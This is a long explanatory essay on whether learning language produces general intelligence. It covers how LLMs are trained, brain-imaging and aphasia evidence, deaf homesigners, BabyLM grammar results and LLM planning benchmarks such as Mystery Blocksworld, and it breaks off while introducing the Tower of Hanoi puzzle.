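# What large language models show about whether language produces general intelligence

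## What would show that language gives general intelligence?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and that usually then receives further training. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. A single LLM can hold conversations, write programs, summarise documents and solve mathematical problems, though it does some of these much better than others.

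Since long before computers, philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about whether language, besides expressing thoughts, gives people thoughts they could not otherwise have. Daniel Dennett speculated in 1996 that language changes a mind so much that it may be a mistake to call minds with and without it by the same name. The philosopher Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, holds that LLMs support this idea. On the opposing view, language passes on what other faculties have already worked out. The evidence used to come only from people and animals, and researchers may not deprive a child of language to see what happens. An LLM allows something closer to an experiment, because it starts with random weights and engineers then train it on text. The conclusions we can draw about language depend on what else they train it on.

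### How engineers make an LLM

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that did come next, and adjusts the network's weights so that the forecast would have been slightly better. The penalty it tries to lower is

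−log p(next token | tokens so far),

averaged over the whole body of text. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 0.69; a model that gave it one in a hundred pays 4.6. Nobody labels the nouns or marks the valid arguments. The network that comes out of this stage is the base model.

Predicting the next word often requires only knowing which words tend to follow which. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that a network can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" from simple transition probabilities. Other predictions require more. Rothschild described to GPT-4o a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and asked what would happen. Predicting that the roll will move towards the short leg takes some grasp of tables, cylinders and gravity. Models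 are also trained to predict passages that set out premises and then a conclusion, just as they are trained on any other text, so getting better at prediction can mean getting better at inference, though only tests can settle whether a given model has done so.

Base models know a great deal but converse badly. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary on the relation between linguistics and LLMs, notes that the public ignored GPT-3 but was astonished by the fine-tuned version that OpenAI released as ChatGPT. The difference is post-training, which typically has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to predict tokens, but in sample instructions and good answers to them. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores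 them, and the weights shift towards the attempts that scored well. Reasoning models are LLMs that have learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps, before answering. This matters to whether language gives general intelligence, because a model rewarded for a correct proof or a working program learns from being right rather than from imitating what somebody wrote.

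Most companies keep their recipes to themselves. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published theirs in full, down to the data.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Amount | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | web pages 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6% |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | about a fifth synthetic mathematics, a fifth code, 14% questions and answers, 8% written-out reasoning, 6% instructions; the rest web pages and PDFs |
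| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, by model size | long documents, with scientific PDFs as a key source |
| Post-training | a small share of the computing | sample answers, preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat |

The training stages in the first three rows produce the base model and use more than 90% of the computing. So even the base model has been trained on instructions and worked reasoning before post-training begins.

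### Fluency and reasoning

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) separates two parts of knowing a language. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of language right. An English speaker knows that *blick* could be a word but *bnick* could not, that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" takes "are" although "bedroom" is singular, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. Formal competence also includes knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine in a sentence. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world. It draws on capacities that are not specific to language: reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and social understanding.

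The distinction is motivated by evidence from the human brain. Kean and colleagues (2026) review this evidence and write that thinking seems neither to use linguistic representations nor to need them. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten object to how others use the distinction. They grant that an LLM probably relies on different mechanisms for noun–verb agreement and for medical diagnosis, but they argue that this does not make its diagnosing independent of language, since the model learned to diagnose by learning from language. The objection is sound, but it concerns what we can infer from finding two mechanisms. The definitions still hold, and the two kinds of competence are still different things to test for.

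General cognition, unlike functional competence in one field, is the ability to draw good inferences across many subjects and to combine them, including in unfamiliar cases. For Rothschild, a system reasons generally if it makes reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the domains that psychologists study, such as number, location and the behaviour of agents with goals, joins information from several of them in one inference, and does so by something better than memory. No single test can establish that. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, notes that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard American mathematics contest, but scored less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Later models may well have closed that gap, but a top score on a hard test is still weak evidence of breadth.

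Rothschild imagines a system that writes faultless, idiomatic English and stays roughly on topic, but makes no sense. Asked why different US states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. Its formal competence is excellent, but it could answer almost no questions. Nothing in this description is contradictory, so a machine's fluency does not by itself establish that it can reason. Real systems have come close to this. In samples that Mahowald and colleagues collected, GPT-2 continued "The meaning of life is" with grammatical sentences that were hard to make sense of, while GPT-3's continuations were both grammatical and coherent.

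The imagined system has learned English, but it would be poor at predicting what people write in English. Pages that ask about state birds mostly go on to give some sort of reason, so a good predictor has to rate a reason as more likely than a remark about nests. A machine could therefore master the form of a language without learning to reason, but it could hardly predict everything people write in that language without learning to reason. Much of the dispute about LLMs depends on whether "learning language" means mastering its form or predicting what people write.

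### Three claims and the evidence for each

Discussions of LLMs and thought often run together three claims:

1. Learning language is sufficient for general cognition in a machine.
2. Acquiring language was the main step that set human cognition apart from that of other apes. This is the language threshold hypothesis.
3. AI has had, or may yet have, a single unlock comparable to language: one advance that by itself opens a wide range of abilities previously out of reach.

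Any of them could be true without the others. A machine might learn to reason from text only because the people who wrote the text could already reason, and their ability might have had little to do with language. Language might have transformed an ape that already had eyes, hands and a social life, but do nothing comparable for a network that has none of these. The decisive advance in AI, if there was one, might have been a network design or sheer size.

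The word "gives" in the question can also refer to three different relations. Language is *sufficient* for general cognition if a suitable learner can acquire general cognition from enough language alone. It is *necessary* if nothing attains general cognition without it. It makes a *causal contribution* if general cognition comes sooner, with fewer resources or to a higher level with language than without. Evelina Fedorenko, a professor at MIT and one of Mahowald's co-authors, separates the first two. She takes the human evidence to establish that language is not necessary for thinking, and then asks whether it could be sufficient. Rothschild accepts that language is not necessary. He considers LLMs a "possibility proof" that exposure to large amounts of text can unlock broad reasoning, and he thinks language makes such reasoning computationally tractable. That is a claim about causal contribution,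 and it is compatible with much of what Fedorenko says.

Whether language is enough to produce general intelligence depends on the learner. Programs that only count short sequences of words never came near general reasoning, so the claim about machines is about language combined with a large modern network and a great deal of computing. The cleanest test would be to train a network only on ordinary prose, then give it problems whose solutions the prose did not contain. Solving them would show that language can be enough, but failure would show little unless the network were comparable in size to the best ones.

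To test whether general intelligence requires language, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on non-linguistic data, using non-linguistic versions of the tasks. They predict that the networks without language would manage the kinds of intelligence found in animals but struggle with analogy, a sophisticated understanding of other minds and learning arbitrary new skills. Rothschild makes the more modest claim that only language-trained systems have so far shown broad reasoning, and he lists results that would refute it. One is a system, trained without any language, that continues videos in ways that show a strong grasp of causes, agents and numbers. Another is a program that learns unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does.

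Psychologists designed most of these tasks for humans, so a story about a character with a false belief may measure one thing in a child and another in an LLM. Sean Trott raised this difficulty, which all such tests share, in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a 2025 symposium by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues. Researchers' intuitions differ about when a task measures different things in humans and LLMs.

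The main evidence for the language threshold hypothesis has to come from humans and their relatives: adults who lose language, children who grow up without it, apes, and the archaeological record. LLMs can supply one premise, that a route from language to general inference exists, but they cannot show that our ancestors took it. Rothschild notes that LLMs have far less innate structure than people, far more text, and none of the non-linguistic abilities. LLMs also learn from what generations of capable people have written, which the first speakers could not do, so their training looks more like schooling in a literate culture than like the origin of language.

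Evidence that a single change unlocked general intelligence would come from the history of AI. Many unrelated abilities would have appeared together after that change, and no other change could have replaced it. Developers can sometimes test this by training a model without the change and seeing which abilities it lacks. If abilities appeared one at a time, each after a different addition to how models are built or trained, that would count against the claim.

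### What else is in the training

Current models are hard to use as evidence because almost none of them learned from language alone. The same five confounds recur.

An LLM learns facts, explanations and worked solutions from its training text along with grammar and vocabulary, so its abilities may come from that content rather than from language itself. Rothschild concedes that the benefit comes from large amounts of information encoded in language, and that in an LLM nobody can separate the effect of this information from the effect of learning the language. In the extreme case, the training text includes the test questions, and the model's score then measures memory.

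Training data also includes code, which spells out procedures step by step in an artificial language with exact rules. Developers include much more of it than random sampling would. Ettinger and colleagues drew their pretraining data from a pool that was about 1.5% code, but code made up 6.9% of what they used. They chose such proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures, scoring them on a set of tasks, and calculating which mixture should do best. Developers therefore select training text partly for the abilities that researchers later report, so it is not a natural sample of human writing.

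Google DeepMind pretrained Gemini 3 Pro on images, audio and video as well as text and code, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). If the model did well on a spatial reasoning problem, for example, that result alone would not show what language contributed.

The effect of reinforcement learning is probably the hardest to isolate. Gemini 3 Pro's post-training drew on data for multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Mahowald and colleagues observe that formal competence appears in models that have only predicted text, while functional competence often improves with later training aimed at it. Post-training could be adding the ability or bringing out one already present. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten lean toward the second explanation, because a relatively small amount of supervised training is enough, but only on top of a sufficiently large base model. Testing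 a base model does not fully settle the matter. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining data includes reasoning traces from other developers' reasoning models, so its base model had already trained on text produced by models that had undergone reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues also released versions of Olmo 3 in which reinforcement learning is applied directly to the base model, with overlapping data removed, so that others can study what each stage contributes.

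The last is scale. Mahowald and colleagues cite 100 million words as within the range a child has heard by age ten. Olmo 3's pretraining data is 20,000 to 60,000 times as large, assuming one to three tokens per word. An ability that appears only with that much text is little evidence of what language does for a child. Scale also distorts comparisons between machines, because a small network trained on video and a huge one trained on text differ in size as well as in training data.

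### Why forecasters care

Tenenbaum describes the current wave of AI investment as a bet that learning patterns in language at sufficient scale could produce superhuman ability. He is sceptical because he thinks intelligence begins with a capacity to model the world, which children and animals have before or without language. He still thinks the bet is worth making for those with a trillion dollars.

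Different explanations of how models gain general ability imply different patterns of progress. If predicting language itself produces general cognition, more text and computing should improve many abilities together. If general ability comes mostly from the content of the text, it is limited by what people have written, unless models can generate useful material of their own. If it comes from reinforcement learning, progress should be fastest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and slower where judging an answer takes long experience or years of waiting. And if a single advance can produce general ability, past trends are a poor guide to the next such advance. That possibility is part of why people disagree about how abrupt takeoff would be, meaning the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

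## How far does human thought depend on language?

Before LLMs, researchers studied this question by scanning brains and by testing adults who had lost their language or never acquired one. The results look contradictory at first, because adults who lose language can keep a wide range of abilities, while adults who grew up without one lack some abilities that most children have.

### The language network

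*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that people use language to share their thoughts, not to have them. Its first evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Volunteers read sentences and lists of made-up words in the scanner, and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences form the language network, in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. This network responds when people understand or produce speech, writing or signing, and it is sensitive to both word meanings and grammar. If people thought in sentences, it should be active whenever they think.

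The brain's language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, hold things in working memory, read computer code or infer what someone else believes. Other areas do this work. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task, including mathematics and unfamiliar problems, and the theory of mind network responds when people think about other people's thoughts.

Logic is a hard test for this view, because an argument seems to consist of sentences. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning…*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) gave healthy adults (29 of them, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*) several kinds of puzzle in the scanner. In one, volunteers saw that the list 5, 7 had become 7, 5, 7 and had to work out the rule. In the comparison condition, the experimenters told them the rule and they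 only had to apply it. Volunteers also judged whether conclusions followed from premises, and half of these problems used made-up words ("If the tep is ag…"). Some were harder than others. For example, given that a large block is never yellow, it is easier to infer that this large block is not yellow than that this yellow block is not large. In a third task, volunteers picked the odd one out of four geometric patterns.

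The language network showed little or no extra response to the harder version of any of these tasks. Finding a rule engaged the multiple demand network, and deduction engaged areas outside both networks. Volunteers read both the easy and the hard arguments, so the comparison cancels out any language processing the two share. It shows that harder deduction adds little or no activity in the language network, but this falls slightly short of showing that deduction never uses that network.

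Some wordless tasks do activate the language network. Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, found that it responds when people interpret pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. People with severe language loss did the picture task as well as people without it, so the task does not depend on that activity. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) scanned native signers of Japanese Sign Language as they solved picture puzzles and watched signed stories. In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, they argue that linguistic factors do enter into reasoning.

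### Losing language

Brain scans can show which areas are active during a task, but not which ones the task needs. To find that out, researchers study people with aphasia, the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties with extensive damage to the left hemisphere. The men could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, where order matters in a similar way.

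| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (out of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction, half with negative answers (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division, half with fractional answers (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums in which brackets change the answer (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

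The men rarely made the mistake of ignoring the brackets and calculating from left to right. They could also produce a series of numbers that kept growing without reaching a limit. For example, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on. Two of them had trouble with number words but not with digits, so they were probably not calculating in words.

However, all three still understood many single words, although they had lost grammar and most of their speech. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) notes that in earlier case series, the people with global aphasia, which affects all aspects of language, also had the most severe difficulties with numbers.

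Kean and colleagues also reported on two patients who understood sentences no better than chance but scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a test of reasoning about visual patterns. One of them appears to be S.A., tested about twenty years later.

In studies of larger groups, people with aphasia do less well at reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 people whose left-hemisphere strokes had spared their language. When asked to arrange pictures into a story, the people with aphasia scored 35% on average and the others 61%. On matching photographs of faces, which needs little reasoning, the scores were 81% and 84%. A second experiment, with 81 patients, used a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the rule without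 warning. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six sorts, compared with 4.4 for the others, and those who understood speech least well tended to do worst.

These results show that the two impairments often occur together, but they are weaker evidence that one causes the other. The people with aphasia in the first experiment had lost about four times as much brain tissue as the comparison group, a difference that is hard to correct for statistically. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that language areas lie close to areas that support reasoning, so one stroke can damage both. In the first experiment, arranging the story was meant to be the test of reasoning, but fewer people with aphasia were clearly impaired at it (13.5%) than at spotting what was missing from a picture (about 19%).

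A few people like S.A. are enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires grammar, whatever the group averages are. Language might still help with reasoning, since nobody knows how well these people would have done with their language intact.

### Growing up without a language

Some deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and never meet anyone who does. Many invent gestures to communicate with their families. Researchers call these gestures homesign and the people who use them homesigners.

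In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua. All had jobs and could compare the value of coins and banknotes. When they saw a card with one, two or three objects, they always held up the right number of fingers. For larger sets they were right only 44% of the time, even with no time limit, though they usually came close. When they had to match one set with another, they were right on 33% of the sets larger than three. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school were right on 91%, and deaf users of American Sign Language on 94%, so neither deafness nor missing school explains the difference.

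The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. In another test, the experimenter put objects in a box and held up fingers for the total. If she then stirred the objects or made another change that didn't affect the total, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. If she removed one object or doubled the set, they always changed the gesture. But they lacked a reliable way to find out which number it was. A memorised count list provides one, but Spaepen and colleagues leave open whether such a method has to come from language, since tally marks, digits or an abacus might also work.

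Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested whether homesigners can predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do, using a method that needed almost no language. Each participant chose a plate of four cookies over a plate of two, then discovered that the four were fake. The participant was then offered a small sum for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer, who didn't know the four were fake, would choose. The right answer was the four fake cookies, but all four homesigners predicted the two real ones, which they themselves now preferred. They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that held a key, though they could easily tell what another person could see.

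The comparison groups did better, but only half of each passed the cookie test. Three of six people from the first generation of Nicaraguan Sign Language users, who began creating the language as deaf pupils around 1980, passed, as did four of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. If each homesigner had the same one-in-two chance of passing as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. Half of the people who had heard Spanish from birth also failed, so the test must require something besides language.

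Baldo and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a woman they call Chelsea who was born deaf and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. On a set of visual puzzles, she solved every item that required only seeing the pattern, but just 20% of those that required reasoning about relations. Her parents and two of her sisters scored in the normal range on a harder version. Chelsea had also had no schooling, whereas her parents had left school after the sixth and ninth grades.

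### Words as an aid to thinking

Researchers can also disrupt language for a few minutes through verbal interference, in which people repeat words or syllables while doing a task, making it hard to talk to themselves. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten cite evidence that this makes people worse at learning rules and at attending to one feature of an object while ignoring the rest. People with aphasia have similar trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Baldo and colleagues report that tapping a rhythm disrupts reasoning much less than repeating syllables does, so distraction alone does not explain the effect.

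People who use inner speech might still manage without it. Repeating syllables also occupies brain areas outside the language network that plan speech movements. Kean and colleagues think such findings have straightforward explanations in which language and thought remain separate.

Experiments on nameable categories avoid this problem because participants do only one task at a time. People learn a new category more easily when its parts have names, such as the colours red and blue, than when they are shades that are hard to describe. Features with names may also be more familiar, so experimenters have to rule out familiarity as the explanation. Still, the result suggests that a person's vocabulary affects which distinctions are easy to learn.

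### Can language build an ability it does not run?

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten do not dispute that adults use different brain areas for language and reasoning, but they argue that language may still have helped build the ability to reason. Skills that develop together can become separate with practice. For the same reason, finding separate parts for language and reasoning inside an LLM would not show that the two developed independently.

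The researchers who tested the patients accept this reasoning. Varley and colleagues write that one ability may be independent of another in adults even if the other helped it develop, and Kean and colleagues say that their results do not bear on how children learn to reason. S.O., one of the three men who could still calculate, had been a university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics. He presumably learned mathematics with the help of teachers and books, even if he no longer needed language to use it.

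The findings on false belief and exact number fit the reply that people need language to acquire an ability but not to go on using it. People with aphasia generally pass false-belief tests, while the homesigners failed them. Similarly, Varley's patients kept their grasp of exact number, which the homesigners never fully acquired.

Fedorenko and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. The first is that the language network is already distinct from the reasoning networks by about age four. But a four-year-old has had years of language, and they list what happens in these areas between six months and three years as an open question. Their second, better reason is that people who grow up without language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and causes, and acquire rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning come late. So complex thought in general does not have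 to begin with language, though this does not explain the specific gaps in exact number and false belief.

A lack of information might explain the homesigners' difficulties. Somebody without a language misses most of what other people say, including how they count and what they believe. Perhaps the homesigners needed this information, and language was only the usual way to get it. The human evidence cannot settle this because language and the information it carries arrive together, and LLMs trained on ordinary text have much the same problem.

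### From Fodor to Dennett

The main theories differ in how much they say language contributes to thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gives it the smallest role. His language of thought hypothesis holds that people think in an inner code, separate from English or any other natural language, whose symbols combine by rules much as words do in sentences. Fodor argued that children must have this code before they can speak, because learning a word involves guessing what it means, and they need a code in which to represent the guess. The evidence from scans and patients fits this theory, but it would also fit a brain that thinks without symbols. The resemblance between thoughts and sentences doesn't prove much either because, as Kean and colleagues observe, computer programs and melodies have the same nested structure.

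Fedorenko and colleagues leave open what format thought takes, but hold that language is for communication. They point out that common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort, and that many words are ambiguous, which is efficient when listeners know the context but would be strange in a code for thinking. On their view, language transformed human life by letting each generation build on what the last one knew. The linguist Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (2024), replies that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves.

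Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten argue that language is also a tool for thinking. Almost anyone can learn number words, though very few people could invent them, and a vocabulary contains thousands of such ready-made abstractions. This can be true even if nobody thinks in words. Their position fits the evidence best, because it allows for both S.A.'s arithmetic and the homesigners' difficulty with sets larger than three.

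The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke go further and claim that language does something nothing else can. Spelke holds that infants and many animals have separate systems of core knowledge for subjects such as objects, number and space. Language can describe all of these, so it lets people combine information from the separate systems. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (Spelke, 2017) discusses one test case, the natural numbers, which a rival theory treats as a product of evolution. Another test case is finding a hidden object in a rectangular room after being spun around. Small children use the shape of the room but often ignore a coloured wall, whereas adults combine the two ("left of the blue wall"). Baldo and colleagues report that another team gave a task of this kind to five people with aphasia and found that language was not critical, although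 that team thought it probably helped. So adults can combine such information without intact language, but it is less clear whether children can learn to do so without it.

Dennett's suggestion that language makes a different kind of mind is the most ambitious of these positions and the hardest to test. Aphasia provides little evidence about it, because the patients' minds had developed with language before the damage. Homesigners are a better test. They earn a living, understand what others can see and know that taking an object away changes the number. That does not look like a fundamentally different kind of mind, but their gestures have some of the structure of a language, and they have always lived among people who talk. Chelsea's family used no homesign with her. She did household chores and looked after younger siblings before she had any language, but she too grew up in a speaking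 household.

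## Can a model be fluent without being able to reason or plan?

Small language models can be fluent without being able to reason or plan. They write grammatical English and usually rate a correct sentence as more likely than a faulty one, but they do little better than guessing on simple questions about the world. S.A., the stroke patient, had the opposite pattern, since he lost most of his language but could still do arithmetic. For large models, the answer has changed more than once since 2023 and now depends on what kind of reasoning a task needs.

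### Small models with good grammar

Mahowald and colleagues compared the output of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with that of older programs. GPT-2's remarks on the meaning of life were puzzling but grammatical. A program that counted three-word sequences in *Moby-Dick* and a neural network of a type common in the mid-2010s had both failed to produce a grammatical passage. In their view, strong grammar first appears at about GPT-2's scale and seems to level off at a high standard in the much larger LLMs that followed, although the functional competence of those models was still patchy. They also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language.

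In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) looked for the smallest network that could still write coherent English. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand, and trained networks on those stories alone. Networks with fewer than 10 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of the largest GPT-2, wrote several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. When GPT-4 marked the results, the marks for grammar stopped improving at a smaller network size than the marks for consistency did. Some of these networks could still make simple inferences, such as what a girl who likes cats and dogs might ask for after her mother refuses her a dog. A small network can apparently be both fluent and fairly sensible if it has to write about only a narrow enough range of things.

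BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, uses more natural text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists the standard collection's contents: 29 million words of talk with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Wikipedia in simple English, and the rest from other dialogue. The collection has no program code or sets of instructions and answers. Entrants may substitute their own text, but models trained on this collection come closer than almost any others to having learned from ordinary language alone.

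The usual grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the best model in the first competition fell only about 3% short of human performance, and that many others came close to Llama 2, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens.

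Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) are less impressed in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. The best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, whereas individual people score about 90%. On the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples, a model with GPT-2's design scored 65%. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training it on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Children have adult-like grammar by five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. They hear each sentence once, while most of these models train on their whole dataset three to ten times.

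Their grasp of the world is far worse. A test called EWoK changes the context and checks whether the model changes which continuation it rates as plausible. Guessing again scores 50%. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) reports grammar and EWoK scores for ordinary transformers, the type of network behind almost all LLMs. Three training runs on 10 million words averaged 65% on grammar and 51% on EWoK. Three runs on 100 million words averaged 73% and 53%.

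*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports attempts to raise a French model's score on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. The model was trained on 100 million words. Extra Wikipedia articles chosen for the test, facts from dictionary definitions, and relevant text in the prompt all left the score between 49.9% and 51%. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded the leading entries in the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026. Those entries scored 67% to 73% on grammar, but 36% to 41% on choosing sensible physical actions, where guessing scores 37.5%.

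The low BabyLM scores on entity tracking are weaker evidence of failure. In this test, a text describes objects moving between boxes, and the model has to pick the right contents from five options. The leading entries scored 17% to 29%, but *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that models that learn by filling in hidden words score about 42% before any training and do best on the problems with the most moves. For these models, the scores reflect the length and wording of the options rather than any ability to follow the moves.

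### What keeps improving after grammar levels off

Researchers can also track how a model's grammar and reasoning develop as it trains on more text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 saved stages in the training of Pythia, a family of research models. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2026) tested ten stages of OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3.

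| Base model | Grammar | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 1 million to 30 billion words | Within 9 points of people at 100 million words; gains only 6 more by 30 billion | A test of commonsense with ambiguous pronouns improves markedly only between 1 and 30 billion words |
| Pythia, up to 300 billion tokens | Levels off at about 4 billion tokens | Keeps improving through the rest of training |
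| OLMo 2 (7 billion weights), up to about 4 trillion tokens | Emerges at about 10 billion tokens | School mathematics, science questions and commonsense keep improving afterwards |

Grammar comes first in all three. The amounts of text differ partly because small training runs repeat the same text many times, while OLMo 2 had been trained on its main collection only once. These are all base models, so reinforcement learning did not cause the later gains. The content of the training text may have contributed, however, because Pythia and OLMo 2 were trained on program code and technical writing as well as ordinary prose.

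Grammar scores also level off early because there is less grammar to learn. A score on BLiMP cannot rise much once it is close to a person's, while scores on a school science test have more room to rise. The curves therefore don't prove that a model learns grammar and reasoning by different means, but they do show that it can learn most of the grammar while learning very little science or reasoning.

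More text cannot make up for a network that is too small. The three smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, did no better than chance on many of the tests of knowledge and reasoning, although they were trained on as much text as the largest. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) compared 23 openly released models ranging from 135 million to 32 billion weights. As size grew, scores for remembering facts rose about twice as steeply as scores for language, although the language scores included some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights scored 0.69 on language, close to the 0.71 of an OLMo 2 model ten times its size.

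In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, also develops after basic grammar. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models on it but gave up because the models had seen too little text. They cite an earlier finding that the parts of a network needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

### Planning with blocks

A model can pass most of these tests by recognising a likely answer. Planning tests are harder to pass this way, because the model has to produce a sequence of actions in which every step is legal and the last one reaches the goal. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench to measure this ability, and its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI since the 1970s.

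In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose that C is on A, and that A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps:

| Step | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Succumb C |
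| 3 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Overcome B from C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

After step 2, B has to go on C before A goes on B. The goal requires both, but if A goes on B first, the hand has to take it off again before it can lift B. A planner has to account for the way one part of the goal can get in the way of another.

The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, is the same problem with misleading names. The prompt states all the rules, including that "attack" works only on an object with the properties "province" and "planet", and only when "harmony" holds. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally easily because it uses only the structure of the rules. A model that depends on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

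In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the best ordinary LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, solved 62.6% of the plain problems. No ordinary LLM solved 5% of the disguised ones. People also reason less well about unfamiliar material, so we should expect some drop, but a drop this large suggests that the models relied heavily on familiar text.

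The same study tested an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it usually failed to identify problems that had no solution.

A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested three reasoning models on tasks from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld (*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2025). GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the tasks still made every model worse, though by less than in earlier studies. The claim that LLMs cannot plan no longer stands, but at the end of 2025 they still planned better when the words were familiar.

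### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complicated enough. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

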